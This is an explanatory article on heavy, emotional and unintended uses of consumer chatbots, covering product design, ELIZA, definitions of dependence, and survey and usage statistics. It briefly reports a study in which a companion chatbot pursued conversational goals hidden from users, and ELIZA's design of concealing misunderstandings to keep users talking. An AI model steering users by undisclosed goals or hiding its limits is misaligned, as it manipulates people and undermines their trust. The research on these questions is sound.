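# Heavy, personalised use of consumer chatbots and uses their designers did not intend

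## What are consumer chatbots, and what are they meant for?

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product that members of the public use for themselves rather than through an employer. The user types or speaks, and the software replies in fluent prose on almost any subject. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Many of them want help with an essay or a piece of code. Some also talk about their troubles, for hours at a time and over many months, and come to treat the software as a confidant, a counsellor or a partner. This happens both on products that companies sell for companionship and on those they offer as general helpers. With general helpers, it is less clear whether the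 user has misused the product, surprised its maker or used it in a way the company offered.

### How a chatbot is made

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. Next, in pre-training, software gives a neural network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of what follows with the real continuation, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that the next prediction is a little better. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled role or manner.

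In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers. People also judge its outputs, and the training process then rewards the kind of answer they preferred. Most of what a user would call the chatbot's personality, including its politeness and readiness to help, comes from this stage.

Last, developers wrap the model in a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The product often includes memory, meaning notes or summaries of earlier conversations that the software gives to the model in later ones. It also includes standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, that set the chatbot's role and tone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, outside developers who build on its models, and users can conflict, so OpenAI ranks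 them by authority. A user can therefore ask for a new name or a more playful tone, but cannot lift the company's firmer limits by asking. Developers also keep updating the product after release, so a chatbot's manner can change from one month to the next even if the user hasn't changed any settings.

### Assistants and companion apps

Consumer chatbots include general-purpose assistants, which their makers offer for many tasks, and companion apps, which their makers sell as friends, partners or characters. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) cites Replika and Character.AI as platforms explicitly designed for social companionship, and describes a wider shift in chatbots from tools towards companions.

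The two kinds of product can share the same underlying technology, and one company can build its product on another company's model. Much of the difference comes from the later stages. Yun and colleagues built a companion, "Day", on a language model and gave it conversational goals that users did not know about at first. Twenty-two adults talked with Day for a month, about 75 hours in all. When Day kept asking for more about a feeling, some participants felt pushed and took its persistence as a sign of intention. When the researchers later disclosed the hidden strategies, some participants felt more in control and others felt disenchanted. The study shows that hidden instructions can change how a conversation feels to users, but a group of 22 is too small to show how common such reactions are.

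### Three meanings of "intended use"

The intended use of a product is what its maker offers it for. The maker's marketing, its rules for use and the behaviour the design encourages all indicate what that use is, but they can conflict. Suppose, for example, that a woman of thirty asks ChatGPT to be her boyfriend. She gives it a name, and she wants it to greet her in the morning, ask about her day and tell her that it loves her.

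One way to judge what a chatbot is meant for is to look at how its maker presents it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". On that description, a user who asks the chatbot to be her boyfriend is asking for something outside its purpose, because a boyfriend is not a tool. But the same passage commits OpenAI to giving users as much freedom to use and customise the tool as is safe and feasible. Few uses clearly fall outside an offer that broad, so marketing is a weak test of what any general-purpose assistant is meant for.

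OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid a long list of uses, among them weapons development, fraud, real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. Romantic role-play between an adult and the chatbot is not on the list, so the woman breaks no rule. If she were fifteen, a sexual version of the same request would breach the policy, which forbids "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". The rules are less definite about a fifteen-year-old who wants a romance without sex. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts romantic role-play among the higher-risk subjects on which the model should take extra care with teenagers.

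*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, describes the intended default personality as "warm, thoughtful, and helpful without seeking to form emotional bonds". The post rejects giving the assistant a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, which it says would invite unhealthy dependence. OpenAI later added a section to its Model Spec on real-world ties. In an announcement quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said the section was meant to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. These aims weigh against the woman's request. However, one reader commenting on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* objected to an instruction that Claude should not let users grow attached, saying such a policy is especially hard on people who have no other relationships.

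A product's behaviour is stronger evidence about its design than the company's account of its aims. ChatGPT is warm by default, is available at any hour, and will take on many roles if a user asks. These features may lead a person to form a bond that the company did not intend. To find out whether they do, researchers have to observe how the chatbot responds and what its users do next.

The rules allow the woman's request, but it conflicts with OpenAI's description of the product and with the stated aims of the design. It is still unclear what effect the design actually has. On Replika, asking for companionship would have been the ordinary use of the product.

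It also helps to keep apart three words that people often use loosely about such cases:

- A use is unintended if the maker did not offer the product for it.
- A use is unforeseen if the maker did not expect it.
- A use is prohibited if the maker's rules forbid it.

A romance with ChatGPT is arguably unintended, but it is no longer unforeseen, since OpenAI has published guidance about emotional bonds. OpenAI also plainly foresaw cheating in exams, because it prohibits it. The neutral term is "repurposing", which means using a product for a purpose its maker did not offer it for. The term includes many harmless uses and applies whether or not the maker foresaw them.

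### ELIZA

The first recorded case of people using a chatbot in ways its designer did not intend dates from about sixty years ago. In the early 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. He named it ELIZA, after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady.

ELIZA was much simpler than a modern language model. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned each sentence for a keyword, used a template to split the sentence around it, and put the pieces back together in a stock phrase. For example, one template looked for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program dropped the opening, kept "hate", and printed "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark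 such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. The keywords and rules were in a separate file, the script, so the same program could play different roles. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them.

Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist for his program because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world during an interview. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. The program therefore needed no stored facts about boats, and Weizenbaum pointed out that the impression of being understood came from the speaker.

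In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum's larger purpose with ELIZA was to build a platform for studying how people and machines interpret and misinterpret each other, and that the program's fame hid this. The historian Pamela McCorduck had instead described ELIZA as an attempt to simulate or caricature a Rogerian analyst. Shrager disputes her account, citing a recently discovered manuscript that Weizenbaum signed and the full title of the 1966 paper, which presents a program "for the study of natural language communication between man and machine". On either account, Weizenbaum was not offering therapy, and in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) he wrote that psychotherapy was not his field and that he had no intention of pursuing therapeutic implications.

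People responded to the program in ways that went beyond this purpose. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that they were not dealing with a human, and he warned that the psychological example might "run away with what it is supposed to illustrate". People still retell a story from a year later about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program over a long period and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

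In 1967 Weizenbaum described this scene to show how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. But in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he used it to illustrate how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, which had startled him. He concluded that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces the passage.

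That is a strong conclusion to draw from this evidence. Someone typing about private matters may want her employer to leave the room whatever she believes about the computer. First-time users of DOCTOR were also told to imagine a problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of what looked like belief may have been pretending. The Eliza Archaeology project compared the surviving versions of the best-known ELIZA conversation and found signs that somebody had tidied it before publication. The episode documents a designer's surprise at what people did with his program, and the secretary wanted privacy with it even though she knew it was a machine. But this does not establish that people grew attached to ELIZA.

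Weizenbaum wrote that one of DOCTOR's principal aims was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing the program's misunderstandings, and he thought this aim had to change. ELIZA was meant as a research instrument, but its design encouraged the behaviour that startled him.

### Use, attachment and dependence

Weizenbaum wrote about emotional involvement in general terms. Later researchers needed more specific terms, because a person can spend a lot of time with a chatbot without feeling anything for it.

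Heavy use means a large amount of use compared with other people, measured in hours, days or messages. The threshold varies between studies. Engagement is broader and includes how often, how long and how intensely a person uses a product. Neither is harmful in itself. A programmer who uses an assistant for six hours a day to debug code is a heavy and highly engaged user, but may switch to a rival product without missing the old one.

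Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot, and one sign of it is sadness when access ends. It can form without heavy use, so somebody who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes each night may miss it badly. Emotional dependence goes further, because the person relies on the chatbot for emotional needs, finds the reliance hard to reduce, and lets it displace other sources of support such as friends or a therapist. Problematic use is use that continues despite harming sleep, work, study or relationships, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. It can occur without any bond, as when a student loses nights of sleep to an interactive story but doesn't care about the chatbot that produces it.

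Companies do not always define these categories as researchers do. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's term "emotional reliance" covers signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. That definition combines part of emotional dependence with part of problematic use, so a company's count of "reliant" users is not directly comparable with a researcher's count of dependent users.

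### Trials and effect sizes

A survey can show that heavy users are lonelier than light users, but it cannot show whether the chatbot made them lonely, whether lonely people sought it out, or whether something else, such as losing a job, caused both. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, so the groups are alike on average at the start. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause, at least for those people, that product and that length of time.

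Researchers often express the size of a difference between two groups as Cohen's d, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If one group averages 42 on a loneliness scale, the other averages 40, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58 per cent of the higher-scoring group are above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

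## Why do people start using chatbots, and why does their use grow?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49 per cent said they used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in August 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked everybody whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would answer yes to the first question and probably no to the second, so the new wording is more likely to understate growth than to exaggerate it.

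Part of the rise in use comes from more people hearing about chatbots. The share of adults who had heard nothing about them fell from 28 to 13 per cent. In 2024, about 46 per cent of those who had heard of chatbots had used one. Had that proportion stayed the same as awareness spread, use would have reached about 40 per cent, so awareness can account for roughly seven points of the sixteen-point rise. The other nine or so reflect a greater willingness to use chatbots among people who know about them.

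### Who uses chatbots

Using a chatbot and using it heavily are quite different. A quarter of American adults (24 per cent) use one daily, and 4 per cent say they do so "almost constantly". At the other end, nearly a third of users turn to a chatbot less often than several times a week. Age makes a large difference to both, as Gottfried and colleagues' *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) shows:

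| Age | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 | Use them for emotional support or advice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 20% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 13% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 4% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| All adults | 33% | 49% | 24% | 10% |

People in their thirties and forties are now nearly as likely as the under-30s to use chatbots, and at least as likely to use them every day. Men and women now use them at similar rates (50 and 47 per cent), after a gap of 11 points in 2024, though men are still more likely to be daily users. Use differs much more by income, at 66 per cent of adults in upper-income families and 41 per cent of those in lower-income families. Seventy per cent of English-speaking Asian Americans use chatbots, compared with 46 to 49 per cent of White, Black and Hispanic adults.

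For the rest of the world, the best figures come from OpenAI and cover only its own product. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, after reaching 900 million weekly users in late February. The two numbers may not be directly comparable, because "active" need not mean weekly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a set of statistics updated in October, covers messages from accounts that individuals manage themselves and excludes accounts run by employers and other institutions.

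Signals shows the same broadening by age that Pew found. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in early 2026, but older users' share was growing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by the summer, the share sent by people over 35 had risen by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. These shares cover only messages from users who gave their age, and they can rise either because more older people join or because existing older users write more. Pew's numbers show that many older people did join, at least in the United States.

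OpenAI infers users' gender from their first names rather than asking, and drops anyone whose name is not typically masculine or feminine. Gizmodo reported that, by this method, the share of users with masculine names fell from about 80 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in June 2025, so users with feminine names are now the majority. The method works less well in some countries, and OpenAI leaves a country out of its gender comparison when it cannot classify at least half of the active users there. The finding that most ChatGPT users are women therefore applies only to people with easily classified names. Pew asked Americans directly and found identical shares of men and women using ChatGPT.

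Since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Relative growth tends to be higher in places that started with few users. A country that goes from one million users to five million has grown fivefold, while one that goes from 50 million to 150 million has only tripled but has added 25 times as many people.

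### Usefulness and ease of use

Researchers have two main accounts of why people take up a new technology. One is the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis proposed in the 1980s to explain why office workers used some programs and ignored others. In this model, people's intention to use a system depends mostly on two beliefs, and that intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system will help them do their job better, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it will take little effort. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, since a program that takes less effort to run leaves more time for the work itself.

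Pew found that 37 per cent of chatbot users are very or extremely confident in their ability to use chatbots, 46 per cent are somewhat confident, and 16 per cent are not. This only partly supports the expectation that chatbots should be easy to use because anyone who can write a message can use one. Users' confidence also falls with age. Dividing Pew's figures by the number of users in each age group shows that about 47 per cent of users under 30 are very confident, compared with about 26 per cent of users over 65.

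Usefulness seems to matter more. When Pew asked non-users why they stayed away, 60 per cent named lack of interest as a major reason, 45 per cent named distrust of the chatbots' accuracy, and only 29 per cent named not knowing how to use them. Among users, 61 per cent said that chatbots made them more productive and 58 per cent that they themselves were better informed, but only 16 per cent said that chatbots made them happier. Barely a third said that they enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount. Many users, then, find chatbots helpful but do not much like them, which is roughly what a theory designed for office software would predict.

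Pew's survey is not a full test of the model because it asked about everything at once. Respondents' confidence and their sense of usefulness may be results of chatbot use as much as causes of it. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure people's expectations first and then see who took up a chatbot. "Not interested" is also a vague answer, since it could mean that a person sees no use for a chatbot or dislikes the whole idea.

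Young adults are a difficult case for the model. They use chatbots more than any other age group, yet 37 per cent of them expect AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, and only 20 per cent expect it to affect them for the better. People can hold both attitudes if they judge a chatbot's immediate usefulness, such as help with an essay, separately from AI's long-term effect on their lives. Some may also feel they have little choice because their classmates and colleagues already use chatbots. The original model does not account for that kind of pressure, but researchers later extended it to include social influence.

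### Meeting a need

The second account, uses and gratifications, comes from the study of newspapers, radio and television. Elihu Katz, Jay Blumler and Michael Gurevitch set it out as a research programme in the 1970s. It starts with the audience, whose members have needs, such as information, amusement, company or reassurance, and choose among the available ways of meeting them. A chatbot therefore competes with a search engine when somebody wants a fact and with a friend when somebody wants to complain about work. Researchers in this tradition also separate the gratifications people seek from those they obtain, because people often get something from a medium that they weren't looking for.

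A weakness of this approach is that it can explain any use of a chatbot, because one can always name a need that the chatbot must be meeting. The account becomes testable only when it predicts that people with different needs will behave differently. Pew's age figures allow a rough check. Users of every age are almost equally likely to look for information. A little over 80 per cent of those under 30 do so, and about 87 per cent of those over 65. But about 30 per cent of the younger group use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about 9 per cent of the older group. Older users therefore come to chatbots for a narrower set of reasons, rather than just being slower to adopt the same habits. A theory that considered only how useful and easy to use chatbots are in general would miss this.

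The approach is worse at predicting which product people choose. Many people who want comfort from a chatbot probably do not use the apps sold for it. Among American adults, 10 per cent use chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 3 per cent use Character.AI, the one companion app on Pew's list. Some of the rest may use other companion apps, such as Replika, but most probably talk to the general-purpose assistant they already use for other things. Once people have an assistant on their phone, they can take a personal problem to it without paying more or deciding to look for a companion.

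### The reasons people give

When surveys ask people directly why they use chatbots, saving effort tends to come first. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. They recruited participants in the summer of 2025 through an internal newsletter for interns and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants rated several motives on a five-point scale and reported whether they felt dependent on AI. Seventy-four of the 290 said they did.

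People who felt dependent on chatbots and those who did not both gave high ratings to making life easier and to improving their own abilities, with medians of 5 and 4 respectively. They rated managing feelings much lower, with medians of 2 and 1, so even most of those who felt dependent did not think they used chatbots to cope with their emotions. The groups differed more in curiosity, with medians of 3 and 1 for the statement about enjoying getting to know more about the chatbot.

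The participants in this study were young, used chatbots every week and included interns, so the medians are weak evidence about adults in general. They also reflect people's reasons for continuing, which may differ from their reasons for starting. Self-reports probably understate some motives, because it is easier to tell a researcher that a chatbot saves time than that you talk to it because nobody else will listen.

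That difficulty should be smaller on companion apps, whose users have already chosen a product sold as company. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* gives results from a survey of 404 people who regularly use AI companions. Twelve per cent were drawn to the apps to help them cope with loneliness, and 14 per cent used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Even if nobody belonged to both groups, together they would make up only about a quarter of the sample. Most regular users of companion apps apparently came for something else, though some lonely people may have preferred to give another reason. (Whether loneliness leads to heavy use or follows from it is a separate question.)

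These people were not especially heavy users either. Fifteen per cent logged on every day, 42 per cent did so a few times a week, and more than 90 per cent said their sessions lasted less than an hour. In Pew's survey, about half of all chatbot users reported daily use. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it does not support the idea that people who seek out a companion must use it more often than other people use an ordinary assistant.

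Concern about privacy can both draw a person to a chatbot and put them off using it. They may tell it something they want to keep from their family, because no human is listening. Weizenbaum's secretary seems to have wanted this kind of privacy when she asked him to leave the room. But the company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation, and 54 per cent of Pew's non-users gave worry about their personal information as a major reason for staying away.

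People also often say they like chatbots because a chatbot won't judge them. The closest Pew came to this was to ask non-users whether they avoided chatbots because they feared others would judge them for using one. Only 3 per cent called this a major reason and 11 per cent a minor one. This fear therefore seems to keep few people away, but it is still unclear how many users are drawn to chatbots because they won't be judged by them.

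There is even less evidence on the role of cost and access to care. A free chatbot is cheaper than a therapist and has no waiting list, so people may plausibly turn to one when they cannot get professional help. One in five American adults uses chatbots for medical advice, but Pew's figures do not separate those who could not see a doctor from those who wanted a quick answer. Better-off Americans are much more likely to use chatbots, so lack of money is probably not a main driver of adoption overall. It could still be a strong motive for the smaller group who use them as counsellors.

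### What happens after people sign up

Heavy use develops after people adopt a chatbot. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people who had been on ChatGPT for six months sent 50 per cent more messages a day than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If these figures describe the typical new user, light use tends to become heavier. Whether they do depends on how OpenAI calculated them.

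OpenAI sampled one in a thousand accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, and followed their activity to the end of May. For each account, it compared the number of messages in the latest 28 days with that in the first 28. It excluded banned users, users under 18 and anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days. OpenAI does not explain how it counted people who were active in the first month and stopped in the third, and this choice can reverse the meaning of the result.

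Suppose ten people sign up and each sends ten messages a day. Six months later, five have left and the other five send 15 each. Use has grown by 50 per cent if the analyst counts only the people who stayed, but it has fallen by 25 per cent, from 100 messages a day to 75, if the analyst counts those who left as zero. Leaving out the people who left causes survivorship bias. If OpenAI did count leavers as zero, its finding is stronger than it looks. If half the users had left, for example, the rest would have had to triple their messages to produce an overall rise of 50 per cent.

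The result also depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose instead that five of the ten people send five messages a day and five send 15, which makes an average of ten. If the light users leave and the others don't change their use, the average rises to 15, again an increase of 50 per cent. OpenAI's wording suggests that it compared each user with their own first month, which would avoid this problem. But a few people who started with very low use can raise an average of individual changes a good deal, because someone who sent one message in the first month and 20 in the sixth counts as a twentyfold increase.

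The doubling in kinds of task is weaker evidence than the rise in messages. OpenAI used software to sort messages into 53 categories and counted every category a person had ever used, so the count could never fall. Someone who used ChatGPT for four kinds of task in the first month, tried four others once each and then asked only for recipes would still have doubled their count. Sorting errors also inflate the count, because one misclassified message can permanently add a category.

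The six-month result covers only people who joined by about the end of November 2025, roughly the first quarter of the sign-up period, because anyone who joined later could not have reached six months by the end of May. ChatGPT also changed while those people were using it. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and the share of messages that involved images and other media then rose to 7.8 per cent worldwide. Some of the growth may therefore reflect new features, and that part would also have appeared among long-standing users in the same weeks.

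Both theories of adoption give reasons to expect use to grow among the people who stay. Practice makes a chatbot easier to use and shows people what it is good for, and a person who came for help with a cover letter may find that it is also pleasant to talk to after an interview goes badly. OpenAI's figures do not show how many users left, so they cannot be used to calculate the chance that a new user will become a heavy one.

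People's own accounts suggest that chatbot use grows more for some than for others. Milton and colleagues asked young people who used chatbots every week how often they used them and how their use had changed over time, both on seven-point scales. Those who felt dependent reported more frequent use than the others (a median of 5 compared with 3) and a larger increase over time (5 compared with 4). The study does not show whether growing use made people feel dependent, or whether people who already felt dependent were more inclined to remember their use as growing.

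## What do people use chatbots for, and how much of it was intended?

Most messages to consumer chatbots are practical. People ask how to fix a tap, paste in an email to improve or look up a fact, and only a small share of their messages concern feelings or relationships. Yet in one British survey, a third of adults said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Both findings can be true, because someone who asks for comfort only twice a year still counts in the survey but sends very few such messages.

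### What people ask ChatGPT

The main record of ChatGPT use is OpenAI's Signals dataset. For version 3.0, released in October 2026, OpenAI sampled a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. A language model gave each message one of 23 labels, such as "translation" or "cooking and recipes", and OpenAI grouped the labels into seven topics. The first four rows below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which examined all 24 of the dataset's files. The last row is the remainder.

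| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Seeking information, self-expression and unclassified | 24.3% | 37.1% |

Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, project ideas and questions about health and fitness. It has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Over the whole period, the share of messages related to work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent.

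*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that work messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Their share still fell from 47 to 27 per cent, because other messages grew eightfold. Most of the change came from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, rather than from new users with different interests. Some of the fall in technical help may also come from programmers moving to specialised tools. Signals excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

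Most emotional use should fall under self-expression, OpenAI's category for small talk, relationships, personal reflection, games and role play. Rijo reports that people chat with ChatGPT more than they did in 2024. The 2025 paper reported that information-seeking made up 24 per cent of messages in mid-2025. If that share is still about the same, self-expression and messages the software could not classify together make up about 13 per cent. OpenAI publishes only the seven broad topics, so Signals has no separate figure for relationships.

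According to the 2025 paper, 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages between May 2024 and June 2025 were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent were games and role play. By the end of that period, people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, so 1.9 per cent would be roughly 50 million a day.

The low figure surprised some readers because a ranking by Zao-Sanders earlier in 2025 had put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders had collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues think this sample was unrepresentative, and they are probably right, because people have more reason to post about a chatbot that comforted them after a divorce than about one that shortened an email.

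The paper also sorted messages by intent. It classed about 11 per cent as "expressing", which OpenAI defines as any message that neither asks for information nor sets a task. A plain "thanks, that worked" would count, so the figure doesn't show how many messages were about people's feelings.

### Why OpenAI's two sets of figures do not match

The 2025 paper and Signals both show a large rise in the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work. In the paper, it rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent in June 2025. In Signals, it rose from 48.4 per cent in July 2024 to 67.8 per cent in September 2026. The two series already differed in mid-2024, so comparing the paper's 2025 figure with the lower Signals figure for 2026 does not show that personal use has recently fallen.

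OpenAI reused the paper's instructions to the classifier, so they cannot explain the gap. But the samples changed. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million for version 3.0 and recalculated the earlier months.

The two projects also seem to cover different people. Chatterji and colleagues removed users who said they were under 18, which would keep users who gave no age. OpenAI describes the Signals sample as messages from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which would exclude them. If these users write less about work, excluding them would make the work share higher in Signals than in Chatterji and colleagues' data, which is the direction of the difference we see.

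Smaller differences come from how the figures are calculated. The paper's work figures are seven-day averages and its topic figures are 28-day averages, while Signals uses calendar months. OpenAI also adds random noise to the Signals figures so that nobody can use them to learn about a particular message. The noise matters most for small groups, such as one topic in one American state, and should hardly affect worldwide totals.

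It is hard to say how much each of these contributes, so it is safest to compare months only within one series. Both series show personal use growing faster than work use, and writing falling as a share of use.

### Other chatbots and independent records

OpenAI chooses what to count and what to publish, as its competitors do. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel of Stanford told Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel helps to lead the AI Observatory, which combined seven datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent. The combined data cover 24,521 conversations from 5,000 people using 52 models. That is enough to show that use differs between models, but a small sample for measuring anything rare.

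Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is much larger. Its researchers recruited a panel of Americans who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations between July 2025 and June 2026, and analysed 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults. A language model chose one main subject for each conversation from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common subject, at 10.2 per cent, ahead of work and making images.

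The Rutgers team then had a classifier check every conversation for health content, whatever its main subject, and included emotional support in the definition. The share rose from 10.2 per cent, which counted only conversations mainly about health, to 22 per cent. Emotional support made up 20 per cent of this larger group, or about 4.4 per cent of all conversations (0.22 × 0.20 = 0.044). Without emotional support, the share was still 17.6 per cent.

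Microsoft (2026) reports that health was the most common topic among people using the consumer version of Copilot, its assistant, on their phones. The closest figure for Claude concerns advice. *Six Percent of Claude Conversations Seeking Life Advice* (CalcSnippets, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that about 6 per cent of a million conversations sought personal guidance. Of those, 76 per cent were about health and wellness, careers, relationships or personal finance. These figures do not measure emotional use, because personal guidance includes practical questions, such as one about a pension.

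The evidence on companion apps is much more limited. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts, 57 from Replika and 496 from Character.AI. The researchers wanted conversations in which people spoke as themselves, so they removed very short transcripts and role play unconnected with the user's real identity. They kept 47 of the Replika transcripts (82 per cent) but only 98 of those from Character.AI (20 per cent). Donors chose what to share, and some transcripts were removed only because they were short, but the difference suggests that people often use Character.AI to make up stories, while people on Replika more often talk about their own lives.

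### Counting messages and counting people

Reported emotional use is much higher in surveys than in any of these records. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults before a trial of chatbots that try to form a bond with the user. Thirty-three per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily.

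The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27 per cent of US adults used AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes". In Pew's survey, 10 per cent used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Most of the difference probably comes from the wording. Only half of the 27 per cent, or about 13 or 14 per cent of all adults, said they used AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which is close to Pew's figure.

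Other surveys leave out people who don't use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. If half of all adults used generative AI, a third of users would be a sixth of all adults.

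| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Rutgers University | ChatGPT conversations involving emotional support | about 4.4% |
| Pew | US adults who use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes | 27% |
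| Gawel | Users of generative AI who seek help with mental health | nearly a third |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults who sought company or emotional support from AI in the past year | 33% |

The figures at the top and bottom of this table can be consistent. Take 100 chatbot users who behave like the people in the British survey. Four have an emotional conversation every day, which makes 1,460 a year. Eight have one a week, which adds 416. Suppose the other 21 who have such conversations have three a year each, which adds 63. The total is 1,939. If the 100 people average one conversation of any kind a day, they have 36,500 a year, and 5.3 per cent are emotional. If they average three a day, 1.8 per cent are emotional.

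In this example, a third of the people account for a few per cent of the conversations, and the four daily users account for three-quarters of the emotional ones. So a company's figure mostly reflects a small group of frequent users, while a survey's yearly figure mostly reflects people who have emotional conversations occasionally.

OpenAI's figures on health show the same pattern. More than 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, but one in four regular users sends at least one such message each week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*. ChatGPT has more than 800 million regular users, so that is over 200 million people. In the Rutgers panel, 49 per cent of people had at least one conversation during the year in which health was a main or secondary subject.

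The Rutgers and British figures are harder to reconcile. The Rutgers panel averaged about 52 conversations per adult, or one a week. If 4 per cent of the panel had started an emotional conversation every day for a year, those conversations would have made up 28 per cent of the total, more than six times the share the researchers found.

Several things could explain this. The panel may have fewer daily emotional users than Britain does, or people may have shared their conversations for only part of the year. Kirk and colleagues also asked about all AI products, not just ChatGPT. And some people keep one conversation open for weeks, so a daily habit can show up as a single conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gives some evidence of this from the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The average conversation lasted 16.6 hours, with a standard deviation of nearly 200 hours, so people must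 have come back to some over many days.

A similar problem affects the 1.9 per cent figure in the 2025 paper. Chatterji and colleagues call it a share of messages, but they picked conversations at random and then took one message from each. A conversation with 200 messages was therefore as likely to be picked as one with two. If emotional conversations run longer than other conversations, their true share of messages is above 1.9 per cent.

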